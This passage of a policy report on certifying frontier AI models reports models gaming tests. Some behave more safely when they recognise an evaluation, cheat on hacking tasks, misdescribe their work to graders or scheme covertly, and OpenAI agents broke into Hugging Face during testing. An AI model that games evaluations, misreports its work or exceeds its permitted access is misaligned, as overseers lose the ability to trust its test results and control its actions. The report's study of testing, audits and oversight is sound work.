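A regulator should therefore publish both the rate it won't accept and a lower rate at which a developer can expect to pass. The bigger the margin between them, the fewer trials the test needs. If the regulator publishes only the unacceptable rate, a developer that aims slightly below it will usually fail and may reasonably conclude that passing is a matter of luck.

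Retests weaken the criterion. A model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test, but about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of passing at least one of five independent tests, even without any improvement. A company gets the same advantage if it runs the test privately until the model passes and submits only that result. To allow five tries and keep the overall chance at 5%, the tester would have to require 4,583 clean trials each time. After the developer fixes the model, the tester should also use new prompts, since the fix may work only on the prompts the model failed.

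The 95% figure means that a model at or above the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. A model that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to be safe, because if nearly every model submitted were unsafe, most of those that passed could be unsafe too.

### Test prompts are not a random sample of use

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, but neither assumption is likely to be true. Suppose a tester writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 30 times. If the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the tester has 100 independent trials instead of 3,000. A test with no failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 3%, 30 times the limit.

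Real users also do things that no tester thought of, and some deliberately look for failures. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a forbidden answer, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. A low average failure rate is therefore much less reassuring about misuse than about accidents.

Graders make mistakes too. If an automated grader misses half of all failures, a model that fails once in 500 tasks appears to fail once in 1,000. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a harder case. Graders had flagged some of a model's solutions as cheating. Because of how the model described its work, peralice at first took these flags for false alarms, but a closer look showed that the numbers in the descriptions did not match those in the code.

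### What makes models harder to test than games

A console tester can launch a game ten times and count the crashes, but a model's worst harms may be too rare to occur in testing, and nobody can ethically check whether its instructions for a weapon work. A player also has a limited number of buttons to press, whereas a model accepts any text and, when working as an agent, can act on any computer it can reach.

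Experts disagree about how much help with virology is too much for a model to give, whereas everyone agrees that a crash is a fault. Even a clear numerical threshold can go out of date. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than the 10²⁶ computing operations at which California's law starts to apply, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Depending on how the state and the company count later training, some of the most capable models in the world may fall outside the law.

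Models can also recognize tests, and some behave differently when they do. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best.

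Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their result is closer to an upper limit on recognition than to a measure of how often models recognize a test unprompted. It also doesn't show that recognizing a test changes how models behave. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within a few months.

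Evidence about behavior is newer and more mixed:

- Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits and linked test recognition to a specific choice in 43% of the records, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little idea whether this made the model's behavior better or worse.
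- In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected its predecessor, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick study that used one artificial task.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, for better if the description was correct and for worse if it was wrong.

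A test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concluded that a safety claim can also mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

Training can also make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The training reduced covert behavior but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognizing the test.

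Capability tests have a related problem. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A model that finds the answer key gets a score that overstates what it can do without it.

Evaluators can run the same tasks with and without signs of a test, and count the worse result. With a 10% limit on shortcuts, Fable 5.2 would have passed peralice's task when the prompt mentioned a benchmark and failed it otherwise. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognizable each test is alongside its results, so that anyone relying on a safety case can see how much of the evidence comes from obvious tests. Neither step fully solves the problem, because a model may still recognize the disguised version as a test.

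### OpenAI and Anthropic argue over a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and doesn't involve staged scenarios. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

Models read text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible next one. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens:

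loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N), and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Companies measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

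Pachocki proposed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Companies would commit not to cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. He expected further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but said he didn't know what they would be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

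OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supported the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*, but the proposal had a measurement and not yet a criterion. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

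Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

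| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Much of that difference comes from reinforcement learning, which hardly affects pretraining loss. OpenAI's own graph supports Kaplan's point. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

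Kaplan also objects that companies could game the measure. Developers want to score well on most benchmarks, but under a perplexity limit they would want to score badly, which is easier. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but others could be subtler, so Larsen and colleagues think the limit would need technical auditors who read the training code and data and try to bring out hidden abilities.

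He also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Comparing companies is a more manageable problem. Suppose a model's total loss on a sentence is 12. Its average loss per token is 1.2 if it divides the sentence into 10 tokens and 0.8 if it uses 15, although the prediction is equally good. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character on the same text would largely correct for this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared set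 of texts.

Kaplan is right that perplexity alone would make a poor ceiling, but Pachocki hadn't proposed using it alone, so they disagree less than some headlines suggest. Kaplan would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions track the danger more directly, but they still need pass marks, and the first two also depend on how a model behaves in a test. Perplexity has an advantage here because a tester can calculate it from ordinary text, with no scenario for the model to recognize.

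Perplexity is probably best used in a release gate as a trigger for further testing. A model whose perplexity fell below an agreed level would have to go through the full set of tests before release, while a model above that level could still need them for other reasons. Perplexity could not replace those tests, because it measures how well a model predicts text, not whether the model behaves safely.

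### Severity, likelihood and repeatability for models

Microsoft's method of scoring faults by severity, probability and repeatability describes how bad each kind of failure is before anyone sees the results. AI regulators should copy these advance descriptions, which leave a company less room to play down a failure later. They should not add up the scores, because a low score for likelihood can offset a catastrophic score for severity. A regulator could instead set a separate limit for each level of severity, as in this illustration.

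| Severity | Example | Criterion | Clean trials needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Insults a user | Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Serious | Deletes a user's files without permission | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Critical | Breaks into another company's computers | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| Catastrophic | Gives working help with a biological weapon | An expert team gets no such help in a fixed number of hours | Sampling is unsuitable |

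The rates are placeholders, and choosing real ones is partly a political decision about how much risk the public should bear. But the table shows where counting failures over repeated trials becomes impractical. If each trial of a long agent task cost $10, the critical row would cost about $3 million even with no failures. For the catastrophic row, the tester has to search for a failure deliberately, and one confirmed failure should block the release.

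Likelihood also needs a different definition for misuse. A crash in an obscure submenu affects few players, but someone who wants help with a weapon will look for an obscure way to get it and can then post the method online. Testers can estimate how often an accidental failure would occur in ordinary use, but for misuse they should record the time, skill and money it took to produce the failure.

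A failure's low repeatability is less reassuring in a model than in a game. A model's answers vary by chance, so a prompt with a 2% chance of producing a dangerous answer has about a 64% chance of producing at least one in 50 attempts. Testers learn more by checking whether the failure recurs when they reword the prompt, translate it or remove signs of a test. If it does, the model probably has a general tendency that the developer can't fix by blocking one phrase.

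Console testers mostly score each fault separately, an approach that would also miss some of the worst behavior of AI agents. Reading a configuration file, copying a password and connecting to an outside server may each look minor, but together they can amount to a break-in, so testers would have to score the whole sequence of actions. They would also have to contain the agents, which, unlike a game that crashes in a laboratory, can do harm during a test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

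## Choosing who tests, who pays and who can refuse

The body that runs these tests need not be the one that decides what happens when a model fails. A tester has to understand the model, have enough access to it and be free to report a bad result, while whoever refuses a release mainly needs legal authority or control over distribution. Each of the five obvious candidates lacks something these roles require.

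| Candidate | Expertise | Access | Independence | Power to refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own team | Knows the model best | Full | Works for the company that wants to release | Whatever managers allow |
| Hired auditor | Varies | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | None of its own |
| Non-profit evaluator | Deep on a few risks | Whatever the developer offers | May take no fee, but needs another invitation | None |
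| Government institute | Strong on weapons and hacking, where secret information helps | By agreement, or by right if a law says so | Free of the company, less free of politicians | Only if a law grants it |
| Commercial platform | Good on crashes and compatibility | Usually the finished product | Earns money from what it checks | On its own platform |

The platform works well as gatekeeper for games but is a poor fit for frontier models. Sony controls CD Projekt's access to PlayStation owners, but no company has similar control over OpenAI's access to its customers. A cloud service could decline to carry a model, but the developer could still sell it directly. Google both develops models and hosts other companies' models, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI, so these cloud providers have more at stake than an app store earning a commission.

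That leaves the question of whether a private auditor can be trusted, and the best evidence on it comes from factories.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire outside auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in water and air, and sends the results to the state regulator. An audit firm can serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports. But the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, which averaged about 24,000 rupees ($480). That was well below the cost of doing the work, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

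Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half for a two-year reform with four parts:

- A random draw decided which auditor the factory had to use.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees ($900) from a common fund that the researchers had raised.
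- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched these rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the factories that had kept the old system. The table compares the two groups. Its last two rows cover soot and dust from boilers, which auditors tended to report at levels just inside the legal limit.

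| | Old system | Reform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' soot readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked soot readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the factories in the reform, so the drop wasn't simply a result of attracting more honest auditors. The gap between 39% and 14% shows that some auditors were still dishonest.

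The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than at the others. This estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues cap the top 1% of readings. But they had good reasons to believe the extreme readings, because those factories had records of violations.

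Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so the owners seem to have cleaned up where honest reports would have exposed them to those penalties. This is strong evidence that an audit can change conduct, but not that the owners had come to care about the standard itself.

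In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten. Without a regulator willing to impose such penalties, more truthful reports might have changed nothing.

### What carries over to AI

The six companies in the Joint Commitment have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Gujarat's factories also hired their own auditors under the old system, but those auditors' findings went to a regulator, while each AI company's auditor will report to a committee of that company's board.

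The timetable also allows auditors to start work before there is a standard to audit against. Companies have until January 31, 2027, a month after they hire the auditor, to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place. They aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by the same date, but Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the committee could meet before there is an audit to discuss.

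Gujarat's reform made several changes together, so Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each contributed. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize it separately. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. Rechecks do little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to get hired, and assigning auditors at random does little if the fee doesn't cover the work. The study therefore doesn't show whether the common fund would work for an AI regulator that copied nothing else.

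Rechecks should work better for software than for factories, because a second tester can run the same tests on an identical copy of a model, while a factory's smoke can change between the audit and the recheck. Chance still affects the model's answers, but running more trials reduces this problem.

Random rechecks also work less well when there are few audits. Suppose an auditor falsifies the results of ten factory visits, and each has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked. The chance that at least one false result is rechecked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An AI auditor might do only two audits a year, and if it falsified both, the chance would be 1 − 0.8², or 36%. To get back to 89%, the regulator would have to recheck about two-thirds of all audits, and with so few developers it might as well recheck them all.

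A recheck must also produce results that can be compared with the original ones. Two laboratories can compare soot measurements made in the same units, but one auditor can't easily contradict another's finding that a company's controls are "broadly adequate". This is another reason to give auditors numerical criteria and claims that a specified result would disprove.

### Paid scanners that missed planted faults

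Payment-card security shows how certification can fail in software. The card industry requires online shops that handle card data to meet a common security standard. Many must also pass regular scans by an approved company, which the shop usually picks from a list and pays.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested this system in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019). They built a fake online shop with 35 security faults they could switch on and off, then had six commercial scanners examine it. None of the six fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and shops could get certificates while they still had major faults. They also ran a light scan of 1,203 real shopping sites, and 86% had at least one violation that should have made them fail.

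These results show that the certificates were unreliable, but not that the payment arrangement was the cause. Cheap automated scanners miss faults even when nobody has a reason to overlook them, and the study had no comparison group of scanners chosen and paid for by someone other than the shop. The results are consistent with the Gujarat findings but don't confirm them. The real sites may also have changed since their last scan.

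The method is worth copying for AI auditors. Because the researchers had planted the faults, they knew what a competent scanner should find. A regulator could likewise give each applicant a model with a hidden fault, such as copying passwords when it handles certain files, and accredit only applicants that find it. This would test an auditor's skill but not whether it reports what it finds when a client's launch depends on the result, so the regulator would need the rechecks as well.

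### When only the developer has the expertise

The opposite approach is to let the developer's own experts act for the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows certain Boeing employees to approve parts of Boeing's designs on its behalf, since they know the aircraft better than anyone and the agency could not hire enough engineers to do everything itself. It delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification this way. During development, Boeing made the new flight-control software considerably more powerful, but some of the FAA staff responsible for certification did not know about the change.

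The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX cites a 2016 Boeing survey of employees to whom the FAA had delegated authority. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show that pressure caused any particular error, but it does show that many employees felt pressure from their employer despite having formal authority from the regulator. Congress later required the FAA to approve the individuals who do this work and made it unlawful for supervisors to interfere with them.

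AI regulators will be tempted to delegate for the same reason. If they do, they need to keep enough experts of their own to notice when a developer's description of its model is out of date.

### How outsiders test frontier models in 2026

The most important outside testers are METR, the UK AI Security Institute, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. All three depend largely on what developers agree to share.

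| Tester | Access | Time | Can it stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR, a non-profit | Models and some internal information, by invitation | Varies; a few weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models and safeguards, by agreement | Varies by agreement | No |
| CAISI | Early versions from developers that have agreed to share them | Varies; the federal review envisages 30 days | Not by itself |

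Companies sometimes give government testers generous access. In 2025, OpenAI gave the UK institute unfinished safeguards to attack and versions of its models that don't refuse harmful requests. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI examine early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CAISI can't block a release itself, but it belongs to the department that used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline in June, so a company is unlikely to treat its findings as mere advice.

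METR's position shows how things other than money can compromise a tester. It has relied on donations and has not charged developers for its evaluations. But a developer that dislikes its conclusions can choose not to invite it back, much as a Gujarat factory could change auditors. When METR published its GPT-5 findings, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because it drew on confidential information. Readers can't tell whether this requirement changed anything of substance, though it may not have.

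According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments compare badly with those in older industries, where auditors draw extensively on information that isn't public. It recommends auditing the whole organization, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. It argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

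Apollo tests models for scheming and is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in this argument. The argument is still strong, because the agents in that incident did their damage during a test at OpenAI, before any final check on a finished product would have happened.

In September 2026, leaders of frontier companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that this "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute the developer's specific safety claims, which would give them something definite to report. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with how the company monitors its own AI agents, what it permits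 them to do, and whether its models are aligned. The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

GovAI also asks for a clear procedure for escalating a serious concern. The hard part is deciding who should receive the concern. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack "clear decision authority", so an evaluator may have nobody with the authority to act on a concern.

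### Examiners with the government behind them

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes placing teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, whether or not the companies invite them. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while a model is being built. They would deal only with national security and stay out of content moderation and business decisions.

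They would work from a public scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Several agencies, including NIST and the Energy Department's national laboratories, would write the scale within six months and test it against real incidents. The scale would provide the outside criterion that existing frameworks lack.

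The proposal borrows from federal oversight of banks and nuclear plants. But while a nuclear regulator can order a reactor to shut down, the framework doesn't give its examiners, or anyone else, the power to hold back a model. Even with excellent evidence that a commercial model was dangerous, an examiner would have no obvious way to stop its release. The framework does propose penalties for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, but these are part of its plan for AI in high-risk military and intelligence work.

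*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that are meant to fill that gap. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests | How a release stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous model |
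| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A model can't go out until it has approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest, partly because the government would do the testing and could limit how fast capabilities grow. MONITOR looks stricter on one point, because a slow regulator would delay a model, as with FDA approval of medical devices, instead of letting it through.

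None of the bills is law. Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

### Secrecy, scarce expertise and capture

Companies worry that outside evaluators will leak trade secrets or model weights. GovAI replies that having evaluators work inside the company can be safer than sending material out, because they use the developer's systems under its security controls. This is a convincing answer to the risk of theft by outsiders, but it does less to protect secrets when an evaluator later takes a job with a competitor. A regulator would need employment rules to address that risk.

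Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers, after a dispute that involved their contact with METR, suggests that staff need written permission to answer an examiner's questions. The government would also keep details of the federal review to a select group of companies, according to Fortune (2026). Publishing both criteria and results, while keeping weights confidential, would address most legitimate concerns on both sides.

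The shortage of experts is harder to solve, because the companies hire many of the same people and can pay them more. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, describes one answer using an imagined company, Unicorn, which gives notice 45 days before its staff start using a new model. A team then arrives from a national laboratory that has special powers over hiring and pay. Each member specializes in one kind of risk and tests for it at every developer, while the resident examiners follow one company's work day to day. A small group of biologists could cover the whole industry this way, and would notice if one company's safeguards were much weaker than the rest. The scheme still depends on the government being able to recruit these experts.

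Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is the most serious objection to resident examiners. Examiners who work beside engineers for years may adopt their goal of meeting the launch date. Separate specialist teams help because they don't work in the same office as the engineers. In its August framework, ARI (2026) would also rely on government examiners at first and accredit private verifiers only once the market is robust enough to resist capture. ARI and a coalition of other groups repeated the case for independence in a September letter to Senate leaders, arguing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and that audits should therefore be mandatory (ARI, 2026).

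Gujarat's experience suggests that rotating auditors, the usual remedy, may not be enough. The state already limited each audit firm to three years at a factory, but auditors still filed false reports because the next factory would also choose its own auditor. It would be better for the regulator to assign private AI verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers that doesn't depend on the result.

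The levy has to cover the cost of testing. Gujarat's old fees were too low to pay for the measurements, and everyone involved knew the reports were unreliable. If it costs $3 million to test whether a company's agents break into other computers, and the auditor's entire fee is $500,000, the regulator can be fairly sure in advance that nobody will run the full test.

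## Handling failed tests, exceptions, updates and use before release

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026, the day before the White House meeting. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. The company's own researchers had raised the concerns, which is a better sign for its culture than the emails from before the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI has not published the bar, so outsiders can't tell how badly the model missed it or what a corrected version would have to do.

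### What happens after a failure

A binding gate should settle in advance what happens when a model fails a test. The developer needs to know which criterion the model failed, how often, and how to reproduce the failures, as Microsoft tells game studios. The developer should then have to fix the cause, not just the failing examples.

Retesting has to be broader for a model than for a game. A programmer who fixes a crash in one menu can be fairly sure that most of the game hasn't changed. A developer usually fixes a model by training it further, which can change any of its behavior. The examiner should therefore repeat the failed test in full, with new prompts, and run a shorter version of every other test.

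Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely, so the examiner has to count them and tighten the test accordingly. One way to count them is to make the developer register each official test before it starts. Every registered test then appears in the final report, and an abandoned one counts as a failure. Tests the developer runs during development shouldn't count, since counting them would discourage testing, but they also shouldn't use the official prompts.

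A failure can also show that the test was inadequate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited staff use of a model trained for long tasks, which revealed failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. An outside examiner could do the same for the whole industry by giving each new test to every developer.

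### Who can grant a waiver

Some waivers are reasonable. A criterion may turn out to be badly written, or a model that fails a minor test may fix a dangerous fault in the version already on sale. Whoever grants a waiver should not be responsible for the launch date or for the working relationship with the company's engineers. A senior official outside the examination team would be a sensible choice.

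Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and senior management can approve or reject its advice. A rejection can amount to a waiver granted by the people who want to release the model. A safety committee of the board oversees these decisions and can halt a release. The committee has used its authority, but the public learned this from a lawsuit. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in court that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models".

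A regulator should publish each waiver, with the criterion waived, the reason and the date it ends. It can withhold technical details that would help an attacker until the developer has fixed the fault. Publication would have settled the argument over whether Sony and Microsoft passed Cyberpunk 2077 on a promise of later fixes. The waiver should end automatically, so that a developer who misses the deadline has to withdraw the model unless the regulator decides otherwise. A busy regulator will tend to let a waiver continue if it has to act to end it.

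Restricting who can use the model is often better than a waiver. OpenAI already limits some advanced cybersecurity and biology abilities to vetted specialists. A model that fails a criterion for public release may still meet one suited to a few hundred professionals, so the developer can release it to them without dismissing the failure.

### Predictable delays and rare penalties

Suppose a model will earn $50 million a week, and careless work gives it a 20% chance of failing its test and losing four weeks of revenue. The expected cost is 0.2 × 4 × $50 million, or $40 million. If the regulator instead fined 1 careless company in 100, the fine would have to be $4 billion to have the same expected cost. A $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation in California, would have an expected cost of $10,000.

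The example overstates the cost of delay if customers buy the model four weeks later anyway. But delay also has the advantage that managers can plan for it. They can include a possible failed test in the launch schedule, and an engineer can then argue that another week of work now will save a month later. That argument is much harder to make with a fine that may come in three years, after the managers responsible have left.

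Some of the evidence from software supports this. XDefiant's developers planned their launch around the weeks a resubmission would take, and developers of children's apps worried more about removal from Google Play than about regulators. But severe penalties can work too. In Gujarat, the dirtiest factories improved most, apparently because honest reports exposed them to the harshest penalties. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 was rare, severe and hard to predict, and within two weeks OpenAI limited a launch at the government's request. None of these cases compares a delay with a severe penalty for the same developers.

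Companies can also plan around predictable delays. A rich company might schedule an extra month for a failed test and do no extra safety work, or combine its updates to avoid repeated approvals. It is probably best to delay the release when a company reports a failed test and to penalize the company severely if it hides one. Heavy fines for failing would give companies more reason to dispute bad results.

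### The update that crashed eight million computers

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on computers. The update was available for 78 minutes, but it crashed more than eight million Windows devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

Part of CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs as a driver in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can bring down the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that each new Windows version of this software goes through Microsoft's certification program. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files that specify which suspicious behavior the software should look for. Microsoft's tests use the files that are current at the time of certification, but later files,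 which CrowdStrike classes as configuration data rather than code, reach customers without going through the program.

The fault began with a new type of detection rule in February 2024. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the last input, so the software never read it. The first rules sent to customers also accepted any value. On July 19, a new rule required a particular value for that input. The software tried to read a 21st input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved the rule because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

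Microsoft certified the software without catching the faulty code already in it. The update that later triggered that code did not go through certification, so Microsoft had no second chance to find the fault.

Fully certifying every file would also delay protection against new attacks, which customers need quickly. CrowdStrike's remedies included testing each new rule separately and releasing it in stages to increasingly large groups of computers. If it had first sent the July file to 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million.

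### From best practice to a condition of access

Microsoft met security vendors and government officials that September. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes their discussion of "shared best practices" for safe updates. By June 2025, those practices had become requirements of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its program for security vendors. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says vendors must release updates gradually, monitor the effects and test their incident response plans.

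The penalty is loss of access. "If you can't meet the resiliency requirements, you can't be a partner," Microsoft's David Weston said in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. In another CRN interview, *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, he said Microsoft had pushed dozens of vendors to comply and some were taking longer.

The vendors' statements in Microsoft's announcement suggest that the rule affected them differently. WithSecure said it improved how it released updates as part of its work to meet the requirements. SentinelOne said it had followed such processes for years. CrowdStrike said it met all the new standards, but it had introduced staged releases the previous summer, so the outage explains its change better than the rule does. These are friendly statements in a partner's announcement, and they don't show how many faulty updates the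 rule has prevented.

In 2026, Microsoft still required vendors to release updates gradually and was moving security products out of the kernel. *Ensuring Protection & Compatibility Amid Microsoft’s MVI 3.0 Changes*, a forum post by another vendor, Comodo, says that Microsoft has not banned kernel drivers. The update requirements cover how vendors release their products, but Microsoft doesn't have to approve every file. This suits urgent updates, but part of the evidence of compliance is paperwork. For example, WatchGuard wrote *Microsoft AMDR* to demonstrate compliance by describing its release practices. Microsoft's membership rules have also required yearly certification by an independent laboratory, but the listed tests mainly measure how well a product detects malware and would not reveal whether its next update will crash Windows.

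### Which changes to a model reopen the gate

AI companies change their models after release too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that company policies schedule tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new test and how much of the original test to repeat.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
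| --- | --- | --- |
| Further training | It can alter any ability or habit | A short version of every test, and the full set if abilities have grown |
| A new tool, such as access to email | The same mistake can do more damage | Behavior tests with that tool |
| Wider access | More people will look for weaknesses | Attacks on the safeguards |
| A weaker safeguard | Earlier results may have depended on it | Every test that relied on the safeguard |
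| An urgent security fix | The fix may cause a new fault | A quick check and staged release, with fuller tests afterward |

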